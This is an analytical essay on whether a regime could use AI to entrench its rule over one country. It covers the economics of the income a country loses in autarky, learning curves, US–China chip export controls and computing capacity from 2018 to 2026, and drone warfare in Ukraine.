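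Clare also comes closer than the other writers to the single-country version of the fear. In a scenario he calls "one country is lost", a totalitarian government in one large country uses surveillance, AI and other technology to entrench its rule over its own people indefinitely. It could buy, copy or steal the technology rather than invent it. He also suggests that a totalitarian group that took over a great power and stayed there may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

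The 5 per cent in Clare's arithmetic is the chance of both becoming entrenched and gaining a decisive advantage over rivals. His total therefore does not measure this scenario, because a government content to rule its own country might never need such an advantage. If that government's chance of success were 50 per cent, the total would be about 3 per cent, ten times Clare's figure. The 50 per cent is invented, and a realistic number would depend on how well the regime could resist rivals it had not defeated.

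### From a world regime to one country

The global argument shows, at most, that a regime without rivals could stop new ones from arising, whereas the single-country claim requires a regime to withstand rivals it cannot stop, whatever technology they later develop.

| Danger | A regime that dominates the world | One country among rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Nobody else has a comparable army | It needs a nuclear force that can survive an attack |
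| Better AI elsewhere | It can ban the research | It has to match the AI, copy it or defend against it |
| Slow growth | It has nobody to fall behind | It has to keep up, or stay safe while far behind |
| Officials who envy other countries | No freer country exists | It has to hide other countries' success or equal it |

Nuclear weapons protect a country from the first of these dangers as long as the weapons remain secure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe no equivalent protection for a single country against the other dangers. Caplan thought that a closed country would lose in the end, and Assadi leaves open whether defence will prevail. If AI speeds up economic growth as much as the researcher Tom Davidson thinks it might, a closed country could fall as far behind in a few years as Caplan expected it to in a few generations.

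The gap is widest over long periods. Suppose rivals have a 5 per cent chance each decade of finding a way to bring the regime down. It then has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting a century but only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to keep the risk below about 0.7 per cent a decade, while its rivals could keep improving their methods. A regime that dominated the world could reduce the risk by preventing rivals from arming.

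A single country, however, does not have to conquer the world first, which is the step Clare and Caplan both consider unlikely. Their low estimates are therefore not very reassuring if the worry is a regime that lasts for decades instead of millennia. With the same 5 per cent risk per decade, such a regime would have a 77 per cent chance of surviving for fifty years, the rest of most of its adult subjects' lives.

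## Economies of scale and what AI could replace

A single country that tries to outlast its rivals for decades may have to do without anything they refuse to sell it. How poor that makes it depends on why countries trade. AI labour would remove some of those reasons and leave others unchanged.

### Why countries trade

Countries trade partly because they differ in how much of one product they must give up to make another. Even a country that is worse at making everything can gain from this. Suppose one country must give up 100 coats to build a tractor, while another must give up 200. If the first sells the second a tractor for 150 coats, it gets 50 more coats than it could have made instead of the tractor, and the second gives up 50 fewer than if it had built the tractor itself.

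Two countries with identical costs would still trade. Designing a car or equipping a factory costs about the same whether the factory makes ten thousand cars or a million, so each country does better to make a few models in large numbers and trade for others, which also gives buyers more choice. Some products also depend on know-how that nobody has fully written down, because it consists of the habits of a workforce and its suppliers. Buying such a product is usually easier than learning to make it.

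### The income lost in autarky

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in a large family of economic models the loss from ending all trade depends on only two numbers. As a share of real income, it is

1 − λ^(1/ε).

Here λ is the share of a country's spending, by firms as well as households, that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how readily buyers switch suppliers. If foreign goods become 1 per cent more expensive relative to domestic goods, spending on them falls by about ε per cent relative to spending on domestic goods.

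These models estimate the value of imports from what people buy. If people spend a lot on imports even though home goods are close substitutes, the imports must be much cheaper or better. If they spend the same amount but can hardly switch to home goods, even a small price advantage would explain the spending, but losing the imports would hurt far more. Access to imports makes the average basket of goods cost λ^(1/ε) times what it would cost from home suppliers alone. In autarky λ rises to 1, the saving disappears, and real income falls to λ^(1/ε) of its former level, with λ at its pre-autarky value.

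If a country that spends 70 per cent of its money on home goods stops trading, it keeps 0.7^(1/5), or 93 per cent, of its income at ε = 5, a typical value in the research. The loss is about 7 per cent. It rises to 16 per cent at ε = 2 and to 30 per cent at ε = 1, which is the share the country used to spend on imports.

The same formula holds whether the gains come from cost differences or from variety and scale. In the simplest models, economies of scale need no separate allowance because their effect already shows in how much the country imports. The weakest assumption is that ε stays the same all the way to autarky. A country may easily replace the first tenth of its imports but find the last tenth almost impossible to replace.

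### Estimates for large and small countries

The formula gives small losses for the United States. Arkolakis and colleagues put them at 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of income in 2000, when imports were 7 per cent of spending. *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) uses an import share of 8 per cent and gets a loss of 1.7 per cent at ε = 5. Belgium, with an import share above 30 per cent, would lose 7.7 per cent. The paper's full range for the United States is 2 to 8 per cent of GDP.

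The higher figures come from models that treat industries separately. Each industry then contributes its own term, λ^(β/ε), where β is its share of spending, and the terms multiply. An industry with hardly any home production, or a very low ε, can dominate the result. Counting imported parts raises the loss again, since a home-made car with a foreign gearbox is partly an import. In an earlier survey, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013), in *Trade Theory with Numbers*, calculated the loss in several ways from data for 2008:

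| Income lost in autarky | One industry | Many industries | With traded parts | With traded parts and economies of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Belgium | 7.5% | 32.7% | 54.2% | 70.9% |
| Hungary | 8.1% | 29.8% | 55.3% | 91.0% |
| China | 2.6% | 4.0% | 11.2% | 77.9% |
| Russia | 2.4% | 18.0% | 30.7% | −7.1% |

The ranking of large and small countries is more believable than the exact numbers. Hungary would plainly suffer more than the United States, but a loss of 91 per cent is hard to take literally. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare had to use simplified data on purchases between industries in the scale models, because the real data implied infinite gains from trade.

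In the model, Russia's negative figure means that closing the border would make the country richer. This can happen when a country exports goods with weak economies of scale, which probably include oil and gas, and imports goods with strong ones. Autarky would move its workers into the industries with strong economies of scale. Economists have known this argument for protection for a century, but the record of Russian carmakers and aircraft builders since 2022 offers little support for it.

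### Sudden closures and scarce inputs

An ε of 5 is probably too high for a country that loses its trade quickly. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) measured how imports respond to tariffs over time. Governments often raise tariffs because imports have surged, which can distort a simple comparison of tariffs and imports. The paper therefore studied minor suppliers that had nothing to do with the decision to change a tariff. They were still affected because World Trade Organization rules normally require a country that changes its standard tariff to change it for every member. The paper compared these suppliers with exporters that had separate trade agreements, to whom the standard tariff did not apply.

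For each 1 per cent that a tariff added to the price, spending on imports, excluding the tariff itself, fell by 0.76 per cent in the first year and by about 2 per cent after seven to ten years. Including the tariff, spending falls by only about 1 per cent in the long run, so the formula should use an ε of about 1. Boehm and colleagues calculate that this makes the gains from trade five to six times as large as at ε = 5.

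In the first year, total spending on the taxed imports rises slightly because so few buyers have found another supplier. The formula needs a positive ε, so it gives no sensible answer for that year. These estimates come from ordinary tariff changes, and a government facing a blockade can also ration goods and draw on stockpiles. But they fit what happened in Gaza, where households lost more from the blockade than a standard formula had predicted.

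Raw materials make the loss from autarky larger even when a country has years to adjust. *Commodity Trade Matters* (Fally and Sayre, 2018) uses data on 169 of them. A factory that needs cobalt can rarely use something else, mines cannot raise output much when prices rise, and a few countries hold most of the deposits. Although commodities make up only about 16 per cent of world trade, accounting for these constraints doubled the estimated American loss and tripled the median country's. For small countries with few resources, the estimated losses were very large. Most of the loss came as trade approached zero, so a regime that smuggles in a modest amount of a scarce metal may avoid much of it.

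The same problem can occur with a manufactured part, because a factory missing a single component may produce nothing. *Networks, Barriers, and Trade* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) found that the gains from trade are significantly larger when a model allows for inputs that producers must use together.

### Fixed costs and learning curves

A closed country can sell only to customers at home. In many industries, the cost of making a unit falls by a roughly constant share each time the total number ever made doubles, which economists call a learning curve. In 1936 the American engineer T. P. Wright described this pattern in aircraft factories, where the labour needed for each aircraft fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling.

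Suppose the world buys a million machines of one type, and the closed country accounts for 5 per cent of that demand. Designing the machine and equipping a factory costs $2 billion. A producer that serves the whole world then spends another $18,000 to make each machine. The closed country makes one-twentieth as many, so it is 4.3 doublings of output behind. With a 20 per cent learning curve, its cost per machine, excluding fixed costs, is 1/0.8^4.3, or about 2.6, times as high.

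| | Producer serving the world | Closed country |
|---|---|---|
| Machines made | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Fixed cost per machine | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Other cost per machine | $18,000 | $47,000 |
| Total cost per machine | $20,000 | $87,000 |

The numbers are invented, and the comparison is harsh on the closed country, since a single producer seldom serves the whole world. A firm with a quarter of the market would make each machine for about $36,000, so the closed country would pay about 2.4 times as much instead of 4.4 times. It could also copy a foreign machine and skip some of the learning. But the disadvantage persists as long as both sides keep producing at these rates, because their cumulative output doubles equally often.

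Producing only for the home market raises unit costs little for bread or cement, because even a fairly small country buys enough to keep several factories running at an efficient scale. It raises them most for products with huge development costs and few buyers, such as airliners and the most advanced chips.

### What AI labour could replace

AGI would most clearly replace imported skill. A country that now hires foreign engineers or buys foreign software could run its own AI systems instead, if it had the chips and electricity. If robots did manual work as cheaply as foreign workers, low wages abroad would no longer be a reason to import clothes or toys.

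It would replace unwritten know-how and precise machine tools more slowly, for the reasons that have held back Russia's attempts at import substitution.

Market size is a partial exception. In the example of the $20,000 machine, suppose that half of the $2 billion fixed cost is design work and that AI makes this work 90 per cent cheaper for everyone. The cost per machine falls from $87,000 to about $69,000 in the closed country and from $20,000 to about $19,000 for the world producer. The closed country's cost is then 3.6 times the world producer's, down from 4.4 times. The rest of the fixed cost is buildings and equipment, and a producer still needs enough customers to pay for them. An AI that made every factory learn faster would lower costs on both sides without closing the gap. More flexible robots might help a small country more, if they could switch between products without expensive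 new tools.

AI could also make the home market much bigger. If the closed country's demand grew tenfold, it would buy half as many machines as the whole world does now and could make each for about $26,500, only a third more than today's world price. Its people might hardly notice that their economy was closed. But if the rest of the world also grew tenfold, the world producer's cost would fall below $9,000, and the closed country would still pay three times as much. Consumers could tolerate that, but it would be much harder on an army that has to match its rivals' weapons.

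AI labour cannot mine minerals that a country does not have. Suppose a country mines 30 per cent of the copper it uses, and a 1 per cent rise in price raises mining by 0.3 per cent and lowers use by 0.3 per cent. If imports stopped, the price would have to rise to about seven times its original level before supply met demand, and use would fall by 45 per cent. If AI doubled the mines' output at any given price, the price would rise to only about 2.3 times its original level, and use would fall by 23 per cent. But this requires deposits, and a country without any would depend on recycling and on finding other materials. Fally and Sayre's estimated losses are much smaller when they assume that labour can more easily replace natural resources, so AI research on substitutes might eventually matter more than AI miners.

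Dividing the earlier country's imports into three groups shows why replacing most of them may not be enough. It still spends 70 per cent of its money on home goods overall. The figures are again invented:

| | Share of spending | Share made at home | ε | Income lost if only these imports stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services, software and designs | 60% | 80% | 5 | 2.6% |
| Machinery and parts | 30% | 60% | 3 | 5.0% |
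| Fuels and minerals | 10% | 40% | 0.5 | 16.7% |

Losing all three groups would cost the country 23 per cent of its income. If AI replaced every imported service, program and design, which together make up 40 per cent of the imports by value, closing the border would still cost 21 per cent. If robots replaced the machinery and parts too, the loss would be 17 per cent. The result depends heavily on the low ε for fuels and minerals. At ε = 1, the total loss would be 16 per cent, and fuels and minerals alone would account for 9 percentage points of it. A resource-rich country such as Russia would lose much less than one that imports most of its energy.

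### Whether AI makes trade more valuable

So far AI has reduced what a country needs from abroad, but it could also increase that need. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay by Tom Davidson, argues that AGI would create very large gains from trade. The leading country would have abundant cognitive labour, but that labour is worth much more when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which would be in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use their existing machines to build robots. American AI companies would compete fiercely for such deals.

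Suppose a country has ten engineers and ten machines, and each engineer needs one machine to work. Access to foreign machines is worth nothing to it. If AI then gives it the equivalent of a thousand engineers, it can still employ only ten of them at home, but with 90 foreign machines it could produce ten times as much. Real production is less rigid, and robots may in time build as many machines as the country wants. The opposing view is therefore strongest for the years when AI thinking is abundant but robot factories are not. After that, minerals, energy and land would remain scarce.

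Even if Davidson is right, a larger gain from trade need not make a closed regime easier to topple. Suppose a country produces 100 today and would produce 93 in autarky. With AI, it might produce 1,000 if it traded and 500 if it did not. Autarky would then cost it half its potential income instead of 7 per cent, yet its people would be five times as rich as they are today. Sanctions would deny them something they had never had, which is less likely to start a revolt than taking away what they have. The country would still be poorer relative to others than if it traded, and the regime would have less to spend on its forces.

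High gains from trade also make sanctions more expensive for the countries that impose them. A government with large mines or many idle factories would have something every AI company wanted, and some foreign government would probably be tempted to let its companies trade with the sanctioned country.

The same essay treats the lack of self-sufficiency as a serious but not decisive disadvantage. No country can now make every essential product, and even the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines. Davidson supposes, for illustration, that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would make up that loss in about 19 months, and a gradual separation might keep output from falling at all. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that even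 a small nation with a long enough lead in AI could outgrow everyone else, unless it faced a physical attack or a very strong trade embargo.

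## Chip export controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency, 2018 to 2026

AI labour could free a regime from depending on foreign engineers only if the regime had enough chips to run it. China has tried harder than any other country to make its own chips, and since 2018 the United States has tried to stop it. China has nuclear weapons, more than 700 million workers and the world's largest manufacturing sector. If China cannot supply itself with AI chips, a smaller regime would probably find doing so much harder.

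### How companies make an AI chip

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with specialised design software. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the market for this software along with a largely American business owned by Germany's Siemens. Nvidia, also American, designs most of the world's AI chips but has no factories of its own.

A factory uses light to print a chip's design onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. They cost about $250 million each, and ASML has never sold one to a customer in China, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Ukrainian news site Babel. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print fairly fine patterns if the factory exposes the same layer several times, but this takes longer and each extra exposure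 increases the risk of spoiling the chip.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Its main Chinese competitor is SMIC. Both need machines that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material, and American and Japanese companies make most of the best ones.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung held 50 and 33 per cent of the HBM market, and the American company Micron held 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by the Russian outlet CNews. The last step, packaging, joins the memory to the processor. TSMC also does most of Nvidia's packaging.

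The United States controls the chip design software and some of the factory tools, but most of the manufacturing happens elsewhere. So it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, which almost every advanced chip factory uses.

### American controls and Chinese minerals, 2018 to 2024

In 2018 Washington began pressing the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China. In May 2019 it put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, on the Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to sell to it. A year later it extended the restriction to foreign factories that used American tools, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips. Huawei's own chips disappeared from its new phones until August 2023, when it released a phone with a chip that SMIC had made using DUV machines. Huawei claims to have shipped more than 100 million devices with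 such chips since then, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, 2026).

The American rules of October 2022 applied to all of China. They banned sales of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data links between chips. They also restricted sales of tools for advanced chip factories and barred Americans from helping to run those factories. Nvidia slowed the data links on its best chips and kept selling them there. In October 2023 the United States dropped the data-link test and set limits based on computing power instead, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them. Japan and the Netherlands also restricted exports of more of their chipmaking tools in 2023. In December 2024 the United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China.

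China responded by restricting mineral exports. From August 2023 exporters needed a licence to sell gallium and germanium, which are used in specialised chips and infrared optics. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S.* cites American government figures showing that China supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024. The day after the HBM ban, China stopped selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

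### Rare earths and the H200, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China restricted exports of seven rare earth elements, several of which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. The United States blocked sales of the H20 chip and then of chip design software, but reversed both decisions that summer. In October China went much further by copying the American claim over foreign goods. It claimed control over products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

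Washington had just extended its own restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm on the Entity List. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, Washington delayed that rule and China suspended its October measures for a year. *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), by the law firm Clark Hill, describes the exchange as a tactical pause. *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, in The Straits Times, reports that China has since extended its suspension, but only until 10 January 2027. Ordinary licensing continues, so Beijing can still slow particular shipments without ending the truce.

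Trump also decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. Under the January 2026 rule, a company could ship no more than half as many of these chips to China as to American customers, an independent laboratory had to test them, and the United States collected a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips. Companies had asked for more than 3.4 million, according to a congressional report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

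Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and held up most deliveries of Nvidia's H200s. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them.

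A day earlier the American government had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. These companies could not buy Nvidia's best products, but they could legally use them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2022. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. ChinaTalk notes in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, and doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

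### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei now designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC makes them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected that revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with a target of about 750,000 units of the main model, the 950PR. SMIC uses a process roughly equivalent to one that TSMC introduced in 2018 and gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer, though it does not publish the share that work. It reportedly plans to increase its most advanced production fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month.

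Huawei admits that it cannot meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The main obstacle is memory. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found no Chinese company making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, plans limited production of HBM3E by the end of the year, but only 20 to 30 per cent of its output works, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix. If both companies spent the same on each stack they made, including defective ones, a working stack would cost CXMT 2.3 to 3.5 times as much. In tests, CXMT's product also performed more like the previous generation. Yields normally rise with experience, so the cost gap should shrink.

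Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that partly by using stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a problem towards 2030, but it expects the weakness of Huawei's chips to matter more by then, with the chips still three to four years behind Nvidia's.

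Better chips would require better lithography. A team in Shenzhen that reportedly included former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, partly from second-hand ASML components. It produced EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters revealed it that December. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* gives the official target for working chips as 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The mirrors are especially hard to copy. Carl Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML's mirrors, takes months to make and align them.

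In October 2026, a separate Chinese company, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it says produces more than 15 watts. ASML was testing sources of about 10 watts in 2007 and introduced 250-watt ones for commercial production only in 2018 and 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* and The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. Langdao seems to measure its power before much of the light is lost on the way to the wafer, so the comparison overstates its progress. China may need less than the eleven years ASML took, because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have done it. But even a machine that prints a few good chips in a laboratory would need much more work before it could run day and night in a factory.

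China is closer to replacing foreign DUV machines. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun producing its own and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), which drew on Reuters and other sources. The machines still need testing and remain far behind ASML's, but they are much more advanced than Russia's new lithography machine.

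### Smuggled chips, rented chips and the total

China has much more computing power than its factories alone could have supplied. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power at the time. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end of the range is fairly secure. Trade records also suggest that smuggling was extensive. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

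Estimates of the total differ because they come from different dates and because nobody can count smuggled and rented chips precisely:

| Source and date | China's AI computing power, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | about 2 million, implied by its smuggling estimate |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.7 to 2.8 million |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 4.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 6 million, implied by its estimate of rented chips |

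The April range comes from two ChinaTalk researchers who worked separately. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted the supply of chips, while a second article estimated how much computing Chinese companies needed. The two results were close, though the second researcher warned that their errors might have cancelled out. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China to have access to computing power equal to 8.8 million H100s in 2027, about 65 per cent of it on American-designed chips, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews. The forecast predates the rule on rented chips and includes 2.8 million H100 equivalents from renting. If the rule stopped all renting and China found no replacement, the 2027 figure would fall to 6 million.

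Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. Smuggled chips would add about three percentage points, so the five American companies had roughly nine times as much computing power as China. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 16 times as much computing power for training AI models as China. These ratios are approximate because Chinese customers use some of the chips in American-owned data centres.

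### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The gap in AI models looks small by comparison. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so that lag is a rough guide to China's position. In April the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, though the margins of error overlap.

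Other estimates are larger. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests prevent developers from tuning a model to questions they have seen. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap might grow to nine months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, were more impressed by Chinese models, and thought that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, could handle many of the coding tasks that had made so much money for Anthropic, a leading American AI company.

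A gap of a few months in models is compatible with a sixteenfold gap in chips because the computing power used to train the best models grows so fast. Suppose the leader's effective computing power, which includes better algorithms as well as more chips, doubles every T months. A country with 1/R as much and the same algorithms will reach the leader's present position after

T × log₂ R months.

According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the Institute for Progress calculates that a sixteenfold American advantage should put China about 13 months behind. Sixteen is four doublings, which implies that T is about 3.25 months. Increasing the advantage from 16 to 32 times would then delay China by only another 3.25 months.

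The institute attributes the difference between 13 months and the actual 6.5 months largely to distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Chinese government rejects American accusations that its companies do this aggressively. Chinese companies also learn from published research and can avoid approaches that others have found useless.

A single training run also uses only a small part of a country's chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them could do that in 17 days. GPT-5 took perhaps eleven times as much computing, though that estimate is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5 was released. Failed runs and experiments need much more computing power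 than the final run, but a country with millions of H100 equivalents has enough for several such projects.

Replacing a national workforce with AI is much harder than training one good model, because every working copy needs chips. Suppose, for illustration, that one H100 could do the work of ten people. China's 4.6 million H100 equivalents could do the work of 46 million people, about 6 per cent of its workforce, if they did nothing else. The United States could run many times as many AI workers, on models a few months more advanced. A small gap between Chinese and American models' test scores is therefore poor evidence that China could build an AI-run economy as quickly as the United States.

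### Whether controls slow China or speed its independence

People who favour tighter controls can point to immediate damage. Huawei and other Chinese chip companies raised prices by 20 to 50 per cent in September 2026, partly because they pay more for HBM than their foreign rivals do. Tencent's president said the November rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it has lost access to chips. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to use slow and wasteful methods that ASML's customers in Taiwan and South Korea can avoid.

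Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese suppliers customers they could never have won from Nvidia. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to almost nothing within a few years. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips in 2026, which gave other Chinese companies a reason to buy them. ASML's finance chief has warned that further American restrictions would push China to build its own chipmaking tools, though ASML profits from selling to China.

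Both governments have acted as if the critics were at least partly right. American officials apparently concluded that selling the H200 could slow China's drive for independence, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains. Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which protected Huawei from competition but hurt China's AI companies somewhat. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2018. It set up a national investment fund for one in 2014 and founded CXMT in 2016, so the controls do not explain everything it has built since.

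Export controls may well slow China for several years and make it more independent afterwards. The evidence that they slow it is stronger so far, because shortages and low yields can be measured, while an independent supply of advanced chips is only a plan. The size of the gap also makes quick independence unlikely. If Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, matching it within five years would require Huawei's output to grow 1.9-fold each year if Nvidia's stayed flat, and almost fourfold if Nvidia's doubled annually. China could, however, become self-sufficient at a lower level without matching Nvidia.

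The most useful evidence would be the number of working AI chips China makes each month with Chinese memory and Chinese machines. Announced capacity is a poor measure of this, because most of the chips made at a factory with a 25 per cent yield are defective. The critics' case would become much stronger if the number of working chips grew faster than world output while foreign supplies shrank, and the case for controls would become much stronger if it stalled at SMIC's present level of technology. If China progressed as quickly on tools that foreigners still sell freely as on restricted ones, that would suggest that government money matters more than foreign restrictions.

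The November rule could also show how much Chinese models depend on foreign chips. If the United States enforces it and Chinese models fall further behind on private tests, rented chips were probably important. But American companies have also made distillation harder this autumn, which could widen the gap too. To separate the two effects, researchers might compare Chinese companies that relied heavily on rented chips with those that had enough of their own.

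### American dependence on foreign chips

The United States is not self-sufficient in chips either. TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but most still come from Taiwan, and more than four-fifths of HBM comes from South Korean companies. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could therefore stop most of Nvidia's production. China would also lose its imports of Taiwanese chips.

The United States gets advanced chips from friendly countries, while China cannot get the best ones from anyone on reliable terms. This large American advantage depends on allies that also want to sell to China, and it does not protect American factories from Chinese restrictions on minerals. Those restrictions worked quickly. Washington postponed its rule on subsidiaries within a month of China's October 2025 measures. Eight years of chip controls have not forced any comparable change in how the Communist Party governs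 China.

China's best protection against economic pressure in 2025 was its rivals' need for its exports, and it would lose that protection if it stopped trading. A regime without minerals or factories like China's that tried to become self-sufficient could be cut off from chips and have little to withhold in return.

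## Automated defence and cyber resilience, 2022 to 2026

A nuclear-armed regime may be safe from conquest, but its enemies can still raid its air bases, seize a strip of its land or break into its computer networks. If the immunity claim is right, automation would stop these smaller attacks. Cheap drones would inflict too many losses for an advance to continue, automatic air defences would shoot down whatever crossed the border, AI would repair software before hackers could exploit its flaws, and machines would fight without deserting. The war in Ukraine has tested drones and air defences on a huge scale, and British government researchers spent much of 2026 measuring how well AI models can break into simulated networks.

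### Cheap drones and the cost of an advance

Most drones at the front in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Ukraine turned to them in 2023 because it was short of artillery shells. In January 2026 its National Security and Defence Council said that Ukrainian companies could build more than 8 million FPV drones a year and that these drones caused about 60 per cent of Russian losses (*Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check the 60 per cent figure, and the council had a reason to praise Ukrainian weapons.

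Ukraine's drone output has kept growing. In July President Volodymyr Zelensky put it at 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). By October the defence ministry had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). But the ministry also expected Russia to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before (Portal Obronny, *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów*, 2026).

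Tanks and trucks can no longer move near the front without heavy losses. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian serviceman and former member of parliament, says in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that Russian assault groups, which could number in the dozens at the start of the invasion, now often consist of only a few people. Groups that small can advance slowly but can hardly exploit a breakthrough. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has kept a nuclear-armed invader out of Kyiv for nearly five years. Drones are only part of the reason, since Ukraine drove the Russians back from the capital in 2022 mostly with artillery and anti-tank missiles. Russia still holds about a fifth of the country and is still attacking.

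Ukraine also shoots down most Russian attack drones near the front. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) cites Ukrainian General Staff figures for two common models, the Lancet and the Molniya. In the week to 4 November, Russia launched 7,947 of them and Ukraine stopped 7,225, or 91 per cent. A basic Molniya costs about $1,500. If one in eleven gets through, Russia spends about $16,500 for each one that does, which is still cheap if it destroys an artillery piece. A Lancet may cost $68,000, so at the same interception rate Russia would spend about $750,000 for each one that gets through.

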